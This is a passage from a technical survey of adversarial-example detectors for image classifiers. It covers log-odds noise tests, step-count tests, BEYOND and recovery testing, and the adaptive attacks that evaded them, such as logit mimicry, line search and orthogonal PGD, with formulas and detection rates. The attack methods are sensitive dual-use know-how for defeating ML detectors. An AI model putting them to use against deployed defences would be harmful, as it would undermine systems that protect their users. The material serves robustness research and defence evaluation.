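Averaging an attack over noise makes the wrong label less likely to change in the noisy copies, but the test measures how much the label's lead changes. Suppose that for an ordinary cat image, the score for cat leads the score for dog by 10, and by 9 under noise. An attack averaged over noise might produce a cat lead of 40 that falls to 30. No noisy copy changes its label, but the detector still raises an alarm because dog has gained 10 on cat instead of the usual 1. To evade the test, the attacker needs a lead of ordinary size that falls by an ordinary amount.

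Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, built an attack with this goal. For each class $a$, they averaged the logits of ordinary images with that label to get a profile $h_a$, and did the same with noise added to get $h'_a$. Their attack then looks for an image $x'$, within the usual budget, whose logits match both profiles:

$$\min_{x'}\; \alpha\,\|z(x') - h_a\|_2 + (1-\alpha)\,\|z(x'+\eta) - h'_a\|_2$$

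They set $\alpha$ to 0.25, which gives the noisy copies three times the weight of the clean image, and called the method the logit mimicry attack. They ran it on a CIFAR-10 network with 92.7% accuracy, at a budget of 8/255, and compared it with two versions of PGD that used the Carlini-Wagner loss with $\kappa = 50$. Every attack fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time. The table gives the detection rates of the log-odds test at false alarm rates of 1% and 5%. The noise levels are standard deviations on a pixel scale from −1 to 1.

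| Attack | Noise level 0.01 | Noise level 0.1 | Noise level 1 | Noise level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attack | 38.2%, 55.4% | 96.6%, 99.9% | 96.1%, 98.4% | 96.9%, 98.6% |
| Attack averaged over noise | 29.0%, 51.8% | 3.6%, 48.8% | 58.4%, 69.2% | 77.6%, 88.2% |
| Logit mimicry | 0.1%, 0.9% | 0.3%, 2.2% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% |

Mimicry cut the detection rate to 2.2% or less in every setting. That is below the false alarm rate, so the detector flagged ordinary images more often than attacked ones. This is probably because the attack pushes an image's logits toward the average for a class, and most real images are further from that average.

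At the highest noise level, a standard deviation of 10, the test still caught 96.9% of plain attacks at 1% false alarms, even though about 92% of pixel values end up at one of the two extremes and hardly anything of the picture remains. The network's logits for such noise must be nearly the same whichever image it started from, so almost all of the signal must come from the logits without noise. An attack with $\kappa = 50$ continues until the wrong label leads by 50, and the test detects that excessive lead. A detector that flagged very large margins might have done about as well here, without any noisy copies.

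Hosseini and colleagues also tried to build a better detector by training a small neural network on the same information, the clean logits and the average noisy logits, to separate ordinary from attacked images. At a noise level of 0.1 and a 5% false alarm rate, it caught every plain attack and 93.5% of those averaged over noise, but only 1.6% of mimicry attacks. After they retrained it on mimicry attacks, it caught 62.7% of them. They then added the detector's loss to the attack, and the detection rate fell to 1.7%.

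Finally, they alternated between attacking the detector and retraining it, for 25 rounds. The final version caught 83.1% of the original mimicry attacks but 2.9% of new attacks designed against it. They concluded that instability of the logits is not a fundamental property of adversarial inputs.

Their experiments used one noise level at a time, whereas the full detector of Roth and colleagues votes over several kinds and strengths of noise. Matching the profiles for all of them at once could be harder, but a broader 2020 review of adaptive attacks, described in the next section, broke that version too.

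### Why the proof did not protect the detector

Mimicry is consistent with all three propositions. It changes the label, so it must still move the features towards the wrong class, as the second proposition requires. But ordinary images of that class also have features that favour it, and the detector uses only the final logits and how they respond to noise, so it can't compare the attacked image with the original.

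The first proposition describes the best attack for an attacker who wants the largest change in the log-odds. An attacker who wants to evade detection will accept a smaller change in return for normal behaviour under noise. The resulting image need not sit on a sharp peak, so noise doesn't particularly tend to restore the true class. When Hosseini and colleagues added noise to their mimicry images, the true class was not the most likely one at any noise level, whereas with plain attacks on the same network it was over a range of levels.

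A proof that the detector is secure would have to show that noise shifts the log-odds of every misclassified image within the budget by an unusual amount. The mimicry images are counterexamples, at least for the network that Hosseini and colleagues tested.

### Attackers who cannot see the network

Both mimicry and PGD need the network's parameters. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) tested the log-odds detector against attackers who don't have them. Such an attacker trains a substitute network, attacks that, and submits the resulting images to the real system. Some attackers train the substitute on the original training images and labels. More capable attackers train it on the defended system's answers to those images and to extra images they generate.

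An attack succeeds if the system gives a wrong label without raising an alarm. The table gives the share of attacks that failed, with and without the detector. The attack on the substitute is the momentum iterative method, a variant of the basic iterative method that carries part of each step's direction into the next. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes.

| Attacker | CIFAR-10, no detector | CIFAR-10, detector | Fashion-MNIST, no detector | Fashion-MNIST, detector |
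|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training data, no queries | 38.4% | 61.7% | 35.1% | 36.6% |
| 1% of training data, queries | 79.3% | 89.7% | 47.5% | 54.0% |
| 50% of training data, queries | 42.6% | 61.1% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| All training data, queries | 25.9% | 57.8% | 11.1% | 13.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the detector stopped a substantial share of the attacks and was one of only two defences out of nine to improve on the undefended network by more than 25 points. On Fashion-MNIST, it made almost no difference. The detector lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 92.8% to 71.4% on CIFAR-10, and from 93.6% to 75.5% on Fashion-MNIST.

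Roth and colleagues had reported almost no loss of accuracy, so the two groups were in effect testing different detectors. Mahmood and colleagues built their own version that used a single source of Gaussian noise, and calibrated it on very weak PGD attacks, with a perturbation budget of 0.005 on CIFAR-10. Weak attacks are harder to distinguish from ordinary images, which may explain its many false alarms. The improvement on CIFAR-10 might be smaller with stricter thresholds.

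They point out that detection also helps indirectly, by leaving the attacker less data for training the substitute. When the system flags an image, the attacker gets no class label for it, and in these experiments the attacker discarded such images. The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. For an attacker with all the training data, queries raised the success rate by 12.5 points against the undefended network but only 3.9 points against the detector. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the journal version, *Beware the Black-Box* (2021), reports that queries raised the success rate against the detector by at least 20 points. These attackers also never tried to imitate ordinary logits, so the tests measure how well attacks transfer from a substitute, not how well the detector resists an attacker who attempts such imitation without access to the network.

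## Two opposing tests: stability to noise and distance to the boundary

Hosseini and colleagues evaded the log-odds test by making attacked images respond to noise as ordinary images do. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019), Yu, Hu and colleagues combined a noise test with an opposing test of distance to the decision boundary. Noise should barely change the model's prediction for a clean image, but a few steps of an attack should be enough to change its label. They expected an attacked image to fail at least one of these tests.

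### Why the tests seemed to conflict

The noise test measures the prediction shift under Gaussian noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\Delta(x) = \sum_c \big|p_c(x) - p_c(x+\eta)\big|$$

For the step test, the defender attacks the input and counts the steps until its label changes. If $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ steps and $\hat y$ is the classifier's label, the count is

$$K(x) = \min\{k : \hat y(x^{(k)}) \neq \hat y(x)\}$$

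The defender also counts the steps that a second attack needs to reach a randomly chosen class. The detector flags the input if $\Delta$ or either count exceeds its threshold, so it also flags images that take many steps to attack.

Clean images can pass both tests because random noise has to be far larger than the best attack to change a label. A plain attack often stops where noise still disturbs the prediction. An attacker who averages over noise can make the prediction stable by pushing the image further past the boundary, but then the defender needs more steps to move it back across.

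Yu and colleagues observed this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They optimised each image for both a wrong label and a small $\Delta$. After about 100 optimisation steps, $\Delta$ had fallen into the range of clean images, and at about the same point the step counts began to rise above those of clean images. A 2026 experiment, described later, also showed a trade-off between attack success and stability.

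If the boundary were flat, however, the two tests would hardly conflict. An attacked image 0.3 past a flat boundary keeps its label in 99.9% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.1$. On a typical ImageNet photograph, an attack can cover that distance by changing each pixel value by well under 1/255. Any substantial conflict must come from the boundary's curvature, which means the attacker has to move the image further past the boundary before its label becomes stable.

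### Detection rates

The detector caught 97.6% of PGD images and 98.1% of Carlini-Wagner images at a 5% false alarm rate, against plain attacks on ImageNet with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255). Feature squeezing caught 66.9% and 30.4%, respectively. At a budget of 0.1, the new detector's rates fell to 89.6% and 57.0%.

Yu and colleagues also built an adaptive attack, which minimises a sum of four losses:

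$$\lambda L_1 + L_2 + L_3 + L_4$$

- $L_1$ is low when the classifier gives the attacker's label. In the version aimed at probabilities, the attacker swaps the original probabilities of the true and target classes, because excessive confidence would make $\Delta$ larger.
- $L_2$ is the average of $\Delta$ over random noise.
- $L_3$ is low when one gradient step towards a random class nearly reaches it.
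- $L_4$ is low when one gradient step away from the attacker's label is enough to leave it.

The table gives detection rates on ImageNet at a 20% false alarm rate and a budget of 0.1, which often leaves visible distortion. The attacks differ in the form of $L_1$ and in the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

| Form of $L_1$ | Learning rate | Noise test | Steps to a random class | Steps to any other class | All three |
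|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (PGD) | 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 49.4% |
| Cross-entropy (PGD) | 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 0.1% | 49.0% |
| Cross-entropy (PGD) | 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 0.2% | 61.2% |
| Margin (Carlini-Wagner) | 0.01 | 68.2% | 43.6% | 15.4% | 68.8% |
| Margin (Carlini-Wagner) | 0.03 | 10.3% | 80.0% | 4.2% | 71.8% |
| Margin (Carlini-Wagner) | 0.1 | 6.8% | 88.2% | 3.9% | 80.9% |

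Small updates left many images unstable under noise. Larger updates made them stable, but the detector could then identify them by their step count. In the worst case, the full detector caught 49.0% of attacks, or 26.4% at a 10% false alarm rate, while feature squeezing caught almost none under a similar adaptive attack. Counting steps to any other class added little here, but Yu and colleagues found it crucial against attacks in which any wrong label counts as success.

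On CIFAR-10, the worst-case detection rate was 37.4% at a 20% false alarm rate. The classifier tolerated noise of only $\sigma = 0.01$, and clean CIFAR-10 images lie relatively far from the boundary because they have fewer dimensions. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend the detector only where clean images are both stable under noise and close to a boundary. The detector is also slow, taking about five seconds per ordinary image.

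They took the loss curves as further evidence that the tests exclude each other, because $L_2$ returned to its starting level during the attack while $L_3$ stayed high. But the curves would look the same if images that pass both tests existed and the attack was bad at finding them.

### An image that passes both tests

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found such images without putting either test into a loss. They ran 100 steps of standard PGD to get an image $x'$ with a confident wrong label, then searched the straight line between it and the original:

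$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x$$

The search starts halfway along the line. If the image is stable under noise but takes too many steps to attack, it is too far from the boundary, and the attacker moves it towards the original. If it takes few steps but is unstable, the attacker moves it away from the original. Each move halves the part of the line left to search. If an image fails both tests, the attacker starts again with a new $x'$.

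This attack stayed within the original budget and reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet. The detector flagged none of the images. An earlier version, which tried 1,000 points on each line, took several minutes per image because each try reran the detector's own attack. It also sometimes missed a point that a finer search would have found.

Tramèr and colleagues attributed the original adaptive attack's failure partly to its four-term loss. Even two terms are often hard to balance, and they suspected that $L_1$ dominated the other three so strongly that those terms hardly affected the final image.

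The attack code also left out the sign function in PGD. Without it, the step is proportional to the gradient, and the cross-entropy gradient can be as large as 1 for an undecided prediction and $10^{-5}$ or less for a confident one. PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and over 32% with the margin loss in the same setting. This raised suspicion because the two rates usually differ by a few percentage points at most.

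The detector's own step count also left out the sign, so it partly measured the classifier's confidence instead of the distance to the boundary. This probably explains why very confident clean images on CIFAR-10 took so many steps to leave their class. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would have worked better with the sign, but they did not test whether that version would withstand their attack.

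### Few steps as the warning sign

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, also judge an input by how hard it is to attack, but they treat a low step count as suspicious. They reason that training moves the boundary away from ordinary images, while most attacks stop just after crossing it.

With the basic iterative method as the defender's attack, the detector's AUROC on ImageNet was between 0.973 and 0.981 for four kinds of plain attack. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with only 80.3% accuracy, it ranged from 0.712 for the fast gradient sign method to 0.998 for Carlini-Wagner. The detector also needed fewer queries than the mutant networks of Wang and colleagues. At a similar false alarm rate on CIFAR-10, it averaged 14 queries per attacked image and 65 per ordinary image, compared with 67 and 376 for the mutants.

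One detector flags low step counts and the other flags high ones because they were designed for different attacks. A minimal attack takes fewer steps to undo than a clean image takes to attack, while an attack averaged over noise can take more. An attacker who controls how far the input goes past the decision boundary can aim for a step count typical of clean images, much as an attacker can aim for typical entropy.

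Zhao and colleagues called a direct attack on the step count infeasible, because the count has no gradient and checking it requires running another attack each time. The line search worked despite both obstacles. In their only adaptive experiments, Zhao and colleagues raised $\kappa$ in the Carlini-Wagner attack. In one, on CIFAR-10, raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 6 doubled the length of the change but increased the number of steps from 1.4 to 24.

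On MNIST, about 3% of attacks evaded the detector at $\kappa = 20$, and a second detector for large changes caught those. On CIFAR-10, they combined the detector with adversarial training, and the attack succeeded at most 3% of the time. They do not report the same test on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, which would have been easier to attack.

### What thirteen broken defences had in common

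Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, including the detector of Yu and colleagues and the log-odds test. They weakened all thirteen, though not always to zero accuracy. Against the log-odds test they used a feature adversary, which alters the input until its features at an inner layer match those of an ordinary image of another class.

Nearly all thirteen of these defences had been tested against adaptive attacks, unlike most of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner bypassed in 2017. The attacks were often copies of ones that had beaten earlier defences, or they optimised a loss that could improve without bringing the attack closer to success.

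One detector had a separate adversarially trained network for each class and consulted only the network for the predicted class. The original attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes, but that score could come from a network the detector would never consult. Tramèr and colleagues instead attacked one target class at a time and reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% at a 5% false alarm rate.

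Another defence deleted random pixels and reconstructed the image. When its designers tested it, they restarted their attack many times but did not average the gradients over different deletions. An attack that averaged the gradients over 40 random deletions cut accuracy from 35% to 15%.

The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the original ones and used only known techniques. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that researchers must design adaptive attacks by hand. They add that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it.

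### When fooling the classifier alerts the detector

Most adaptive attacks on detectors minimise $L_{\text{fool}} + \lambda s$, where $s$ is the suspicion score. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) explains why this often fails. If $\lambda$ is too large, the attack uses its perturbation budget to lower $s$ for an image that the classifier still labels correctly. If $\lambda$ is too small, the attack needlessly raises the classifier's confidence in the wrong label while the detector still flags the image. The right value of $\lambda$ can also change during the attack.

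Their selective attack works on one goal at a time. It follows the classifier's gradient until the image has the target label, then the detector's gradient for as long as the label holds. However, the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so each step can undo the last. Their orthogonal attack removes the conflicting part. With $g_f$ for the gradient of $L_{\text{fool}}$ and $g_s$ for the gradient of $s$, a step against the classifier follows

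$$u = g_f - \frac{g_f \cdot g_s}{\|g_s\|^2}\, g_s$$

and a step against the detector swaps the two gradients.

Suppose an image has two pixels, the best direction for fooling the classifier is (1, 0), and the best direction for lowering the detector's suspicion score is (−0.8, 0.6). A step of length 1 along (1, 0) makes 1 unit of progress against the classifier but loses 0.8 against the detector. The projection turns the step to (0.6, 0.8), which makes 0.6 units of progress against the classifier and loses nothing against the detector. These figures are exact only for very small steps, because the gradients change as the image changes.

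Bryniarski and colleagues tested both attacks on four detectors. The honeypot defence trains the classifier to respond to hidden patterns, which attacks then tend to reproduce. Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network on the classifier's internal activations. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector is closest to feature squeezing because it compares the classifier's prediction with that of a second classifier that first applies a wavelet transform to the image. The SPAM detector checks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels.

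The table shows the share of attacks that produced the attacker's chosen wrong label without triggering an alarm, at a 5% false alarm rate. The SPAM results are for ImageNet, and the others are for CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Original evaluation, budget 0.01 | Selective, budget 0.01 | Orthogonal, budget 0.01 | Orthogonal, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83.0% | 37.4% | 100% |
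| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 100% |
| SPAM | 3% | – | 98.8% | 100% |

The selective attack succeeded more than twice as often as projection against Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller budget. For SPAM, they replaced the original ensemble of classifiers with a small neural network, so the result is mainly evidence against the pixel features. They also warn against applying the attack blindly to new detectors. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) uses adaptive attacks for defence, by training the detector on images optimised against it.

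An attacker may not need the detector's gradient. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, altered a batch of images so that each got a wrong label while the batch's features followed the same distribution as those of ordinary images. They had to match the features at every layer at once, because when they matched only the fifth layer of a CIFAR-10 network, a test at that layer detected 3% of batches but a test at the fourteenth still detected every batch.

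Although they designed the attack against detectors that inspect whole batches, it also weakened four detectors that inspect single images. With the threshold set to catch 95% of attacks, the false alarm rate of Feinman and colleagues' density estimate rose from 40% under PGD to 95%, which is no better than guessing. For the log-odds test, it rose from 56% to 88%. The log-odds test may have remained slightly better than guessing because the attack does not control how the features respond to noise.

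### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a strong detector would also solve the seemingly harder problem of labelling attacked images correctly. Call a detector robust for an image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it accepts $x$ with the right label and, for every altered image within $\varepsilon$, either gives the right label or raises an alarm. The following classifier then labels every altered image $\hat x$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$ correctly:

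1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it raises no alarm, output its label.
2. If it raises an alarm, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and output that image's label.

The search always finds something, because $x$ itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. It may find a different image $x'$, but the triangle inequality gives

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

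The detector is robust up to $\varepsilon$, so the label it accepts for $x'$ must be right. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct about half as many.

The converse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$, a defender can reject an input whenever the classifier gives a different label to any image within $\varepsilon/2$ of it. If an attacked image within $\varepsilon$ of the original still passed with a wrong label, the point halfway between them would also have that wrong label, which contradicts the classifier's robustness. This detector rejects some clean images, so its accuracy on them is only as high as the classifier's accuracy under attack.

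For a neural network, the search in step 2 is intractable, so the construction does not yield a practical classifier. Tramèr argues that even an impractical one would be surprising, because the construction uses extra computation at test time but no extra data. Nobody knows how to turn such computation into robustness, and the evidence suggests that robustness is limited mainly by a lack of data. For example, models adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 already resist every attack on the training images but still fail on new images.

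The theorem therefore gives a quick check on detection claims. Subtracting the missed attacks, the false alarms and the classifier's ordinary errors from 100% gives a lower bound on the robust accuracy that a claim implies, which can be compared with that of the best known classifier at half the budget. The detector of Yu and colleagues missed 51% of adaptive attacks with 20% false alarms, which leaves 29%, or 7% after subtracting ordinary errors.

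Tramèr applied this check to 14 detectors, and 12 of them implied a better classifier than any known at the time. The table gives the results for four detectors described in this section or earlier ones.

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Implied robust accuracy, at least | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, total length 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Dropout and density | CIFAR-10, total length 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
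| Log-odds test | CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 66% | 79% |
| Noise and step tests | ImageNet, 26/255 per pixel | 7% | 5% |

Many of these detection rates came from plain attacks. Tramèr treats them as estimates of the worst case, which some of the original papers had not claimed. Such estimates can be poor. For one detector, the budget for an adaptive attack on MNIST was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of a different class. An attacker with that budget could often just substitute another digit, yet the detector's reported results implied an implausible robust accuracy of at least 74%.

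Passing the check is weak evidence that a detector works, since the log-odds test passed and two groups still broke it. Failing is more informative. If a detection rate against adaptive attacks implies a far better classifier than any known, either the researchers have made a major advance in robust classification or their attack was too weak. So far, the attack has usually been too weak. The check requires the false alarm and detection rates at the same threshold, so readers cannot apply it to a paper that reports only an AUROC.

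Mathematically proven accuracy figures, which do not depend on the strength of any attack, closely match the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, the classifier that Tramèr used for comparison had a proven accuracy of 39% against changes of up to 4/255, and a detector with a proven guarantee reached 37% against changes twice as large, up to 8/255.

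## Similarity across layers and augmented copies

Most of the detectors above judge an input by the classifier's labels, probabilities or logits, which are what an attacker tries to control. The network's internal features contain much more information. Two images can have the same label and confidence but very different features, so an attack that produces normal outputs may still produce unusual features.

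### How an attack grows through the layers

An attack makes a small change to the pixels, but the change must be large enough at the logits to alter the label, so it has to grow somewhere in between. Random noise may not grow. Suppose a layer triples changes along one direction of its input and halves changes along the other 99. A random change then shrinks to about 58% of its length. Gradient attacks look for directions in which the network as a whole enlarges changes.

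*Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* (2019) compared attacked images with their nearest neighbours at several layers and found that the neighbours belonged to the true class less often in deeper layers. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) traced the attack's growing effect to the ReLU layers, which set negative values to zero, and found that the convolutional layers between them reduced it.

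Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured the growth at every step. They compared clean images $x$ with altered versions $x'$, using four networks on each of CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. If layer $\ell$ has $D_\ell$ features, the growth from that layer to the next is

$$A_\ell = \frac{\|f_{\ell+1}(x') - f_{\ell+1}(x)\|_2^2 \,/\, D_{\ell+1}}{\|f_\ell(x') - f_\ell(x)\|_2^2 \,/\, D_\ell}$$

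The limit for each step was three standard deviations above the average growth under random cropping, mirroring and noise. At one or more steps, 87.5% of attacks and 3.6% of harmless changes exceeded the limit. On average, the step with the largest growth ratio accounted for 70% of the sum of an attack's ratios. That step was usually late. In all four CIFAR-10 networks it was most often the last one, from the final features to the logits, but in two ImageNet networks it was the first.

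Early layers also contribute to a network's vulnerability. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that the features of attacked and ordinary images differed substantially at all levels. Retraining only the early layers on attacked images made a network much more robust, while retraining only the late ones did not. Both findings can be true if the early layers produce small but unusual changes that later layers enlarge.

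All these measurements compare an attacked image with its clean original or with other images known to be clean or attacked. A defender has only the input, and so needs a substitute for the original.

### BEYOND: a neighbourhood of 50 copies

In *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, He, Yang and colleagues (2024) use altered copies of the input to detect adversarial images. (They are a different group from the He and colleagues who attacked feature squeezing.) Their detector, BEYOND, adds a second network, SimSiam, which learned without labels (self-supervised learning) to give an image and its altered copies similar features. They reason that an attacker can easily move one image's features to another class but will struggle to move those of all its copies too.

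The detector works as follows:

1. The classifier labels the input.
2. The detector makes 50 copies by mirroring, cropping, changing the colours and converting to grey, in various combinations.
3. The self-supervised network, with a small classification layer on top, labels every copy. The detector counts the copies whose label matches the classifier's label for the input.
4. A second small set of layers turns the network's features into a representation of the input and of each copy. The detector counts the copies whose representation has a cosine similarity to the input's above a cutoff.
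5. If either count is too low, the detector flags the input.

He and colleagues chose the thresholds on clean images alone, for a false alarm rate of 5%. They also fixed the random seed, so every input gets the same 50 transformations and the attacker can know them exactly. Using more than 50 copies improved detection of plain attacks only slightly.

The label count is similar to a flip rate, except that a separate, self-supervised network labels the copies. This helps if an attack on the classifier does not transfer to that network, but the two networks also disagree on some clean images. On ImageNet, the classifier was 80.9% accurate and the self-supervised network 68.3%, so they must disagree on at least one clean image in eight.

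BEYOND's AUROC was between 0.989 and 0.993 against five plain attacks on CIFAR-10, and between 0.955 and 0.976 against three on ImageNet. The noise and step tests of Yu and colleagues, who had advised against using them on CIFAR-10, had an AUROC of only 0.586 against PGD on that dataset.

BEYOND's detection rates at a fixed threshold are less impressive. At a budget of 8/255 and a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 82.8% of PGD images on CIFAR-10 and 61.1% of fast gradient sign images on ImageNet. Lowering the false alarm rate to 3% reduced these rates to 69.5% and 51.7%.

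The choice of self-supervised network affects detection in the way the theory predicts. The AUROC against PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.965 to 0.893 with DeepCluster v2, which learns to match images to cluster centres instead of matching each image to its own copies. The changes used to make the copies also affect detection. Colour changes, resizing and rotation gave an average AUROC of 0.971, compared with 0.926 for mirroring, cropping and conversion to grey.

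He and colleagues report a running time of 1.12 seconds, compared with 9.22 seconds for a detector that compares the input with stored reference images. They also report 0.715 billion operations, probably for a single image. If so, the input and its 50 copies would need about 36 billion. The added network has 20.6 million parameters, which Yun and colleagues calculate is 11.9 times as many as the ResNet-110 classifier it protects on CIFAR-10.

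### Do BEYOND's two checks conflict?

He and colleagues built an adaptive attack that averages over the copies and minimises

$$L_{\text{fool}}(x') + L_{\text{label}}(x') - \alpha\, S(x')$$

$L_{\text{label}}$ is low when the copies get the attacker's label, and $S$ is the average similarity between the copies and the input. The attack was strongest at $\alpha = 1$, where the AUROC fell to 0.639 on CIFAR-10 and 0.885 on CIFAR-100. At $\alpha = 0$, when the attacker ignored the similarity check, the AUROC was 0.820 and 0.906. The similarity check therefore still helps detection when the attacker tries to fool only the second network's labels.

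They also ran the selective and orthogonal attacks of Bryniarski and colleagues, which avoid balancing several losses. Robust accuracy here is the share of attacked images that the classifier labels correctly or the detector flags. At a 5% false alarm rate on CIFAR-10, the selective attack reduced robust accuracy to 79.6% at a budget of 0.01 and 8.0% at 8/255. The orthogonal attack was weaker, leaving 88.4% and 13.8%. Four older detectors did worse, with at most 0.4% at 8/255, but this defence is also of little use at that budget because the selective attack defeats it on 92% of images.

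Combining BEYOND with an adversarially trained classifier raised robust accuracy under the selective attack to 91.5% at 8/255. This figure is probably too optimistic, because an attacker who knows about BEYOND can always use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks not designed to evade the detector. Against AutoAttack, the same kind of combination reached only 81.3% to 84.4% with four classifiers.

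He and colleagues attribute BEYOND's resistance to a conflict between its checks. The attack has to be large enough to survive the transformations and give the copies a wrong label but, they argue, small enough to keep the representations similar. Because both checks use the same network, their gradients should partly cancel. In support, they found that an adaptive attack with a budget of 16/255 could break either check alone but did less well against both. Above that budget, it could break the whole detector.

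The argument has a gap. It treats the similarity check as if it compared the copies with the clean image, but the detector compares them with the attacked one. If $r$ is the representation, $W$ a linear transformation and $\delta$ the attack, their own approximations give

$$r(W(x+\delta)) - r(x+\delta) \approx \nabla r(x)\,(W\delta - \delta)$$

This is small if $\delta$ is small, but also if the transformation leaves the effect of $\delta$ unchanged. The attacker can therefore move the image's representation any distance, provided the representations of the augmented copies move with it. For example, an ordinary photograph of a cat passes both checks, even though its representation is very different from that of a dog. However, the attacker has to find such an image within the perturbation budget, which is difficult.

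The direct measurements of the conflict are also weak evidence for it. The first version of *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reported how often the two gradients cancelled. With one step size, the rate fell from 56% at the smallest budget to 49% at 128/255. If the rate counts pixels where the gradients have opposite signs, as the paper's illustration suggests, two unrelated gradients would cancel at about 50% of pixels.

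Perhaps surprisingly, the adaptive attack was less effective with fewer copies. He and colleagues suggest that 50 copies made with only four kinds of transformation include many near-duplicates, which give the attacker a better gradient for each kind. Yun and colleagues later compared their own detector with BEYOND using its published figures, without attacking it again.

### Rebuilding early features from late ones

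The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* needs neither a second large network nor 50 copies. Recovery testing uses the network's last features to predict what its earlier ones should have been. For each earlier layer $\ell$, Yun and colleagues train a small network $R_\ell$ on clean images to rebuild that layer's features from those of the last layer $L$ before the logits. The error for a new input is

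$$e_\ell(x) = \big\|f_\ell(x) - R_\ell(f_L(x))\big\|_2^2$$

Suppose an attacker disguises a dog as a cat, and the early features still mostly describe a dog while the last ones describe a cat. The rebuilt early features will then resemble a cat's and differ from the actual ones. Yun and colleagues prove that the error between rebuilt and actual features must rise if the attack changes a layer's features by more than the change in the rebuilt features plus twice the usual error. They do not prove that attacks must exceed this threshold.

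With $m$ rebuilt layers, the score is

$$\text{RT}(x) = \big(\log m - H(\text{softmax}(e))\big)\,\log\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_\ell e_\ell(x)\Big)$$

The first factor is 0 when all layers have the same error and close to $\log m$ when one layer dominates. Three layers with errors of 3, 3 and 3 get a score of 0, while errors of 1, 1 and 7, which have the same average, get about 1.17. Emphasizing a few layers in this way adds little in practice. Removing the first factor lowered the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 1 point, while removing the second lowered it by 10.

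### Prediction change per unit of feature change

No later layer exists from which to rebuild the logits, so Yun and colleagues test those with slightly transformed copies of the input. They start from up to six transformations $W_g$ that leave the image as it is, then train them on clean images to change the features as much as possible while changing the prediction as little as possible. Apart from small constants that prevent division by zero, the score is

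$$\text{LT}(x) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \log\frac{H(p(x))\;\|o - p(W_g x)\|_2^2}{\Delta_g(x)}$$

Here $o$ is a list with 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others, and $\Delta_g$ is the average squared feature drift over the chosen layers. Suppose there are two classes and a transformation moves the features of two images equally far. If one image keeps a probability of 0.98 for its label, the squared distance in the numerator is 0.0008. If the other image's probability falls to 0.4, the squared distance is 0.72, which is 900 times as large.

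The entropy $H(p(x))$ gives more weight to uncertain predictions. Without it, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.986 to 0.594 against PGD and from 0.996 to 0.571 against AutoAttack. The ratio of prediction change to feature change therefore detects these attacks poorly by itself, and an attacker can adjust the entropy.

To combine the two scores, the detector finds each score's rank among clean images and converts it to the value with the same rank in a standard normal distribution. It then squares the two values and adds them. An input at the 97.7th percentile for recovery testing and the 84th for logit-layer testing scores about $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$. Squaring also makes unusually low scores suspicious, which is useful because a confident attack can have very low entropy and therefore a very low logit-layer score.

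### Benchmark results and false alarms

The table gives AUROCs against plain attacks. Square Attack uses only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients. Yun and colleagues used the same classifiers and budgets as He and colleagues.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, Square | ImageNet, fast gradient sign | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
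| BEYOND | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.976 | 0.963 | 0.955 |
| Recovery testing | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.854 | 0.943 | 1.000 | 0.922 |
| Logit-layer testing | 0.975 | 0.996 | 0.975 | 0.962 | 0.979 | 0.941 |
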